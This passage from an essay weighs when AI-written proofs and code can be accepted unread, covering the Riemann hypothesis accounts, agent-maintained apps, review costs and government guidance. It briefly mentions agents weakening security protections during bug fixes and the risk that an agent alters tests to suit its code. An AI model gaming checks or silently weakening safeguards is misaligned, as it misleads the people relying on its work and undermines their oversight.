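Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a longer guide with the help of three AI models, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It explains how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the hard step, but reduces that step to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation on 2 December and also left out the main bound on the primes. Within two weeks, people had a much clearer account of the last two steps and knew exactly where the difficulty was. None of these accounts yet gives a full, readable proof of the hard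 step.

The clearest idea anyone has extracted so far proves a different theorem, Pierre Deligne's 1980 theorem on weights, which includes an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. Mathematicians already had three proofs of Deligne's theorem, and Alpöge suggested a new one in a footnote to his announcement. Somebody posted an expanded account written by AI. Because that account was poorly polished, Zhang (2026) rewrote its argument in five pages in *On an elementary proof of Weil II*, which is dated two days after the announcement.

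At the centre of the argument is a huge sum that has to be small. It has one term for every way of choosing n numbers from a system of q numbers, so there are qⁿ terms. Each term is a complex number of size at most 1. If they all pointed the same way, the total could be as large as qⁿ, but if they point in different directions, most of them cancel. How much they cancel depends on how a polynomial links the n numbers. For q = 101 and n = 10, the sizes are roughly these:

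| How the numbers are linked | Largest possible sum |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 10²⁰ |
| In separate pairs: x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉x₁₀ | 10¹⁵ |
| In a chain: x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x₉x₁₀ | 10¹¹ |

Terms pointing in random directions would typically add up to about 10¹⁰, so the terms in the chain cancel almost as much as random ones would. This is because each link acts as a Fourier transform, a standard operation that multiplies the overall size of a function by √q. The chain has nine links, and each of its two ends contributes another factor of √q, for a total of q^5.5, or about 10¹¹.

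This bound is still slightly too large, but a well-known trick removes the excess. Suppose we want to show that a number a is at most 10, but can only show that aⁿ is at most 1,000 × 10ⁿ for every n. Taking nth roots gives an upper bound on a of 100 when n is 3, about 12.6 when n is 30 and about 10.2 when n is 300. The bound gets arbitrarily close to 10 as n grows, so a can't be more than 10. The trick works because the excess factor stays at 1,000. If it were 2ⁿ, the bound would be 20 for every n. The trick fails for separate pairs because their excess also grows with n.

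The comparison with separate pairs shows which feature makes the proof work, though a reader doesn't need it to verify the proof. The AI's account had proved the general theorem, but Zhang treated only the simplest case because the main idea is easier to see there. Bessis and Tao want mathematicians to get credit for this sort of work. Zhang's work also supports the view that understanding can come later, since the AI's account helped Zhang understand the proof.

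However, it doesn't show that people can recover ideas from Lean code, because Alpöge had already put the idea into a footnote in ordinary mathematical language. The full proof also uses long chains, but their links are theta lifts, which are much more complicated operations that people have been slower to explain.

On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. For people with less background, Dunn (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write an interactive explanation in eight chapters, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*. Six of them explain what the 167-year-old hypothesis means and only one covers the proof, which evidently no one can explain yet.

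Two weeks of evidence supports the idea that understanding can come later, and does so more strongly than Aaronson's estimate of several years might suggest. But the evidence comes from the most famous problem in mathematics, with many of the world's best number theorists paying attention. It also supports Avigad and colleagues, because the people who made progress already knew enough to choose a simpler case or isolate the hard step. The results show that many mathematicians badly want understanding, but they can't establish that it is the whole purpose of mathematics.

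### Programs that have to change

The Riemann hypothesis means the same today as it did in 1859, but a working program's requirements can change daily, as De Millo and colleagues pointed out. If the dog groomer starts charging for late cancellations or switches payment companies, somebody has to change the app without breaking the rest of it. Naur thought this was why programmers needed to understand their programs, and this need for changes seems to make understanding more important for software than for theorems.

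Bessis sees the difference the other way round. Ordinary software has users who can complain when it fails. Lean code never runs the way ordinary software does, and its only user is "the future of mathematics", so its quality depends entirely on whether people can build on it later. He is right that feedback from users can replace some understanding, but the groomer's customers would complain about a lost booking, not about a leak they couldn't see.

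Both arguments are about future changes, so an agent that could make those changes reliably would weaken both. Sernau's version of the Riemann proof shows that an agent can help make very large changes reliably when the result can be checked. He and his colleagues, working with Claude, rewrote a huge body of code in five days, and the checkers confirmed that it still proved the same five theorems. They could make bold changes because any serious mistake would have shown up immediately. The groomer's agent has no such protection. It may drop a rule that nobody wrote down while simplifying the code, and the code would still pass every test.

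There is less evidence from ordinary software, and it is less encouraging. About 18% of the flaws found in Deng and colleagues' audit arose because an agent had added a protection in only some places or had weakened one while fixing a bug. A person who understood the apps, or a better agent, might have prevented many of these flaws.

If the groomer hasn't made a decision, an agent can't find it in the code. Suppose she asks for a £10 charge when customers cancel with less than a day's notice, and one customer cancels because the groomer moved the appointment that morning. The agent can charge the customer, waive the fee or ask the groomer. Even a full understanding of the program wouldn't give it the right answer, which depends on how the groomer wants to treat her customers.

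So a good enough agent removes most of the need for a person to understand how the code works, as long as someone can state what it should do and check that it does. Someone still has to understand what the program is for, which is half of what Naur meant by a theory of a program. The groomer may already understand that without being able to read code.

### Evidence and values

If an AI were never wrong, and could maintain any program and prove any variation of a theorem on request, the argument that people need understanding as a tool would lose nearly all its force. People would still have to decide what they wanted, but they could ask the AI about the consequences. Ng's view would be unaffected, because a mathematician who helps people understand mathematics would have just as much to do.

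Several of the practical disagreements could be tested. OpenAI released 372 families of results, most of which still lack a good explanation. Funders could choose half at random, pay experts to write them up, and count how many later papers use the ideas in each half. If the numbers were similar, Bessis would be wrong that mathematicians can't build on unexplained proofs. For software, researchers could have agents make the same fifty changes to each of a hundred programs, with a person who knows the program supervising half of them, and count the failures in each group.

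Researchers could also test whether AI explanations produce understanding or only a feeling of it. They could ask mathematicians who had studied a proof with AI to give a talk on it, answer questions and prove a related result without help. Someone who had only learned to repeat the explanation would probably be unable to prove the related result.

No such experiment would settle what mathematics is for. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working alone on the hypothesis, has a 940-page manuscript that he admits is far from ready. Someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true has no use for the manuscript once there is another proof, but someone who wants to know why it is true might still hope to find a good idea in it, even if Masullo's proof fails. These two people could agree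 on all the facts and still disagree about whether he should continue.

Idrissi values concepts, structures and explanations more than solved problems, though he calls this a description of his tastes and "not a formula for distributing the world's research budget". The crowd at Thorne's lecture shows that many mathematicians share his tastes, but that doesn't settle how much taxpayers should spend on explaining a theorem already known to be true.

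## When is it reasonable to accept output without understanding it?

Accepting a program or proof without understanding it is reasonable if a failure would do little harm, or if a strong check covers everything that matters. Most private tools meet the first condition. An app that holds other people's personal data usually meets neither, even if it works well. For a theorem with an unread proof, the answer depends mainly on whether software has checked the proof and people have checked the statement.

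### Six questions

The table applies six questions to a program that renames its author's holiday photos, the dog groomer's booking app, and a lemma with a Lean proof that a mathematician wants to cite.

| | Photo program | Booking app | Cited lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad would a failure be, and for whom? | The author loses photos | Strangers get customers' addresses | Other mathematicians build on a false result |
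| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, with a backup | Not a leak | Partly, with a correction |
| Would anyone notice? | Probably the same day | Not a leak | Perhaps not for years |
| How complete is the specification? | Nearly complete | It omits who may see what | Complete, if the formal statement is right |
| How strong is the check? | A trial run on copies | A few tests | A proof checker |
| Who will have to change it later? | Probably nobody | The groomer, through an agent | Anyone who needs a more general version |

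Counting the good answers won't settle a case, because some of them depend on others. The photo program might overwrite half the photos by giving them the same names, but if its author has a backup, he or she will lose only ten minutes. A strong check makes up for the risk of a severe failure only if the specification is complete, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis but isn't for the booking app.

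### What reading is worth

Suppose a programmer could read an AI-written program in 4 hours, at $100 an hour. The program has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and reading would find the flaw 60% of the time. Reading therefore costs $400 and has a 6% chance (0.10 × 0.60) of preventing the harm the flaw would cause. It is worth the money if that harm would exceed about $6,700 ($400/0.06).

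| | Private tool | Customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a serious flaw | $500 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm if nobody reads the code | $50 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm after reading | $20 | $8,000 |
| Saving from reading | $30 | $12,000 |
| Cost of reading | $400 | $400 |

Reading the private tool's code would waste $370, while reading the customer database's code is well worth the cost. That reading still leaves an expected loss of $8,000, because there is a 4% chance that the program has a flaw and the reader misses it. A second reader would be worth another $400 if they found more than 5% of the flaws that the first one missed. Deleting old records might be better value. If half the records are out of date and the harm is proportional to the number of records stored, deleting the old ones halves the remaining loss in a few minutes.

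The harm also depends on how soon somebody notices. If a shop's app undercharges by $2 on ten orders a day, the shop loses $140 if the owner notices after a week, but $7,300 if nobody notices for a year. The larger loss is enough to make reading the code worthwhile.

Cheaper checks are worthwhile at much lower levels of harm. If an AI review costs $5 and finds only 20% of serious flaws, it is worth buying when the harm exceeds $250, so it makes sense even for the private tool. Someone who can't program would find almost nothing by reading the code, so reading it is never worth their time, and the choice is between an AI review and hiring somebody.

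The calculation assumes that people fix the flaws they find. SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real* cites research by the security company Checkmarx in which 75% of firms admitted they sometimes or frequently deploy code they know is vulnerable. If a company fixes only half of what its reviewers find, the break-even harm doubles to about $13,300.

It also leaves out the later benefit of understanding the code. If someone who has read the program can make each change two hours faster, two changes save as much time as the reading took, even if the program had no flaws. The benefit is smaller if an agent will make the changes.

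### Harm to people who did not choose the risk

The owner of the customer database may bear only a small part of the $200,000. Suppose a leak would cost her $5,000 in lost business and her customers the other $195,000. If she counts only her own losses, reading the code saves her $300 and costs $400, so she skips it, even though it would save her and her customers $12,000 in total. Laws that make her pay for the damage narrow this gap but don't close it, because many victims never find out who leaked their data.

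Counting everyone's losses equally would correct that mistake, but it may not be enough. Suppose the total harm would be only $5,000, all of it to customers. Reading the code would cost $400 and prevent an expected loss of $300, so skipping it is cheaper overall. But the owner keeps the $400, while her customers bear a risk they didn't agree to. Someone who cares only about total costs would let her skip the reading, but someone who thinks people need permission to impose risks on others for their own convenience would say she must either ask her customers or read the code.

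One compromise is to give extra weight to harm to people who had no choice. If it counts double, reading the code is worthwhile when that harm exceeds about $3,300, and the owner should read it. The exact weight is a moral judgement. Asking for consent is also problematic, because most customers can't judge how dangerous unread code is, even if a notice tells them the code is unread.

### When nobody knows the flaw rate

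The 10% in the example is made up, and the real rate is hard to estimate. Deng and colleagues found at least one flaw in 91% of the apps they audited, while about 1.3% of the publicly accessible items that RedAccess found contained sensitive corporate data. These figures measure different things, but they can serve as rough extremes. If 91% of programs had a serious flaw, reading a program would be worthwhile if the harm from a flaw exceeded about $730; at 1.3%, the harm would have to exceed about $51,000.

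Both decisions in the table stay the same whichever is right. Reading the private tool's code wouldn't pay even if it certainly had a serious flaw, because the flaw would have to cause more than $667 in harm to justify the reading. Reading the customer database's code pays unless the chance of a flaw is below about 0.33%. The flaw rate matters for cases in between, such as a club's membership list, where a leak might cost $10,000. A programmer could first spend an hour reading the code for the login and access rules, then decide whether to read the rest.

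### Official guidance

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security uses similar reasoning, without the arithmetic. On 26 October 2026 it advised organisations to match their oversight of vibe coding to the risk, with more review, testing and approval as the risk rises. A prototype or internal tool that uses no sensitive data carries less risk than a login tool that handles passwords or personal information, or code that supports critical infrastructure.

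The software developer Martin Fowler sets a firmer limit in *Vibe coding*. He thinks the practice is best for disposable software used only by its author or by a close group of collaborators who understand and accept the risks. Everyone who uses the software has then consented to the risks, and most of the trouble with later changes is avoided. He expects the limits to move as models improve. But software often stays in use longer than its author planned. KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on such risks, observes that many organisations regard prototypes as temporary but use them permanently. Someone who relies on Fowler's limit should therefore reconsider whether to accept the code without understanding it whenever a new group starts using the program.

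British government departments are stricter than the Canadian advice, under which a harmless internal tool could get a lighter review. The Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI* (2026), a standard for the department's engineers, requires suitably qualified and experienced people to review all AI-assisted code before it goes into live use. This rule makes no exception for harmless internal tools, though it does not apply to prototypes that never go live. Teams must also be confident that they understand what they are running, and must plan how to detect failures and recover from them. In Defra's *Security*, guidance from the UK's environment department, human review is essential for all AI-generated code, and security-critical code needs a second reviewer.

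The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) cover software developers, both human and AI, as well as code. Since June 2026, the Directorate has told organisations not to use developers who lack the security knowledge their task requires. An organisation might therefore have to reject a weak model for a login system even if it plans to review the code. But IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* points out that the Directorate hasn't explained how to assess an AI agent's competence, or whether human review can make up for a weak agent.

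The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has more confidence in automatic safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that in March 2026 Dave Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, considered the risks of AI-generated code intolerable for many organisations. He wanted AI to review all code, whoever wrote it, but didn't propose that people read it all. He also wanted fixed rules and secure hosting to limit the damage that bad code can do. For example, an app that can contact only three approved websites can't send customers' records to a fourth. In the cost example, such limits would reduce the harm from a flaw, not the chance of one. The NCSC also conceded that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce", according to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*.

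Singapore may end up close to the Canadian position. In GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too*, Chang Sau Sheong of the government's technology agency argues that code should be classified, much as agencies already classify sensitive data. He worries about officials without technical training who now build their own tools.

The Home Office's uniform rule has a clear advantage because nobody has to judge the risk first, and people who don't know about row-level security could easily classify the groomer's app as harmless. But reviewing everything uses up attention, and at the company that doubled its output, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. A department with plenty of qualified engineers can probably follow the uniform rule. For everyone else, the Canadian approach makes better use of the few people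 who can review code well, as long as one of them also decides which code is risky.

### Before other people use a vibe-coded app

Most of this guidance assumes that an organisation has someone who can read code. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that people who build apps this way usually can't read the code well enough. People who can't program can still take the following steps, though one involves paying a programmer.

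| Step | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delete data the app doesn't need, and use established services for logins and payments | A home-made login that accepts any password | A mistake in connecting the services, such as matching payments by e-mail address |
| 2. Write down who may see and change what, and have an agent in a new chat try to break each rule | A missing database rule, as in the groomer's app | A rule that nobody wrote down, or an attack the agent didn't try |
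| 3. Compare the app's answers with ten real cases, including odd ones | A misread request, such as a library fine of £3.00 instead of 20p | A fault in cases unlike those ten |
| 4. Back up the data, practise restoring it, and keep the agent away from the live copy | Deleted or damaged records | A leak, which no backup can undo |
| 5. If the app handles personal data or money, pay a programmer who knows security to check it | A missing protection that the owner had never heard of | Flaws the programmer overlooks or later changes introduce |
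| 6. Start with a few users who know that nobody has read all the code | Crashes, wrong prices and confusing pages | Faults that users can't see |

The second step is the most useful of those that take almost no effort. The groomer's list might begin with three rules: customers see only their own bookings, people who haven't logged in see none, and only the groomer can change prices. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidelines suggest another that beginners may not think of, which is that ordinary users must not be able to change their own permissions. Otherwise a customer could become an administrator by editing their profile.

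The agent should make these attempts on a copy of the app filled with invented customers, both by clicking through the pages and by sending requests straight to the database. The groomer should ask to see any records it obtains. If the agent logs in as one invented customer and returns another's address, she can recognise the problem without understanding the code. If it returns nothing, that is weaker evidence about whether the app protects customers' data.

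Fowler warns that a model asked to improve a program may introduce errors in parts that shouldn't have changed. The groomer should therefore repeat the second and third steps after every change. An agent can do most of this in minutes, but she should keep the list of rules and the expected answers herself, so that the agent can't change them to suit the code.

These steps are enough for many small apps, but not for one that calculates insulin doses. A wrong dose could do serious harm that patients can't undo, and ten correct answers give little assurance that the eleventh will be correct. Someone who can't program shouldn't release such an app unless qualified people check it.

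### Before citing a theorem whose proof nobody has read

A mathematician who mentions a theorem only as background risks some embarrassment if the theorem is false. If their own proof depends on it, their result may fail too. Suppose each unread prose proof has a 5% chance of being wrong. A paper that relies on one has at least a 5% chance of failing, and a paper that relies on five has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) if the errors are independent.

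| Step | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the literature and ask a specialist | An earlier proof that deserves the credit, or a known counterexample | An old result in unfamiliar terms |
| 2. Compare every condition in the theorem with what the new argument needs | A theorem that is true but too weak | A false step in the theorem's proof |
| 3. Put Buzzard's four questions to the formal proof, or have a model write one if none exists | A false step or a hidden assumption | A subtly wrong definition that the reader also misreads |
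| 4. Test the formal statement and its definitions on known cases, including extreme ones such as 0 | A statement that is false, or true only because it applies to nothing | An error that none of those cases reveals |
| 5. Cite the exact version, say that nobody has read the proof, and mark each result that depends on it | Later results that would otherwise rest unnoticed on a withdrawn theorem | The error itself |

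The third step used to be unrealistic for most mathematicians. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes taking a Lean course in autumn 2025, where he thinks he was probably the worst student. About ten hours of classes taught him enough to later check with confidence that AI had formalised his own papers correctly. He and a collaborator started in early 2026 and had two joint papers formalised in Lean within a month. More than a dozen people in his field have since verified their own papers. The work has become much easier over the year, though it requires a subscription to one of the best models.

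Taylor was checking theorems he already understood, which is easier than checking unfamiliar ones. A mathematician from another field may lack the background to judge the definitions, but the specialist from the first step could look over the formal statement in far less time than it takes to referee the proof.

Taylor also uses formal proofs while he is still writing. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in one of them can spoil the whole paper. Once Lean has accepted a part, he can treat it as a checkpoint and take more risks with the rest. He still thinks formalising a theorem by hand, to the standard of Mathlib, may give the deepest understanding of it, and a formal check lets him choose which parts deserve that effort.

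Sometimes the third step fails because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions or the model doesn't finish the formalisation. This is only weak evidence against the theorem, since many correct proofs are hard to formalise. The mathematician can then read the proof, wait for somebody else to read it, or state the new result conditionally, as "if theorem A holds, then so does theorem B". Number theorists published many theorems in this form, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Readers knew what those theorems depended on, and when the hypothesis was proved in November 2026, the theorems became unconditional without any changes to their arguments.
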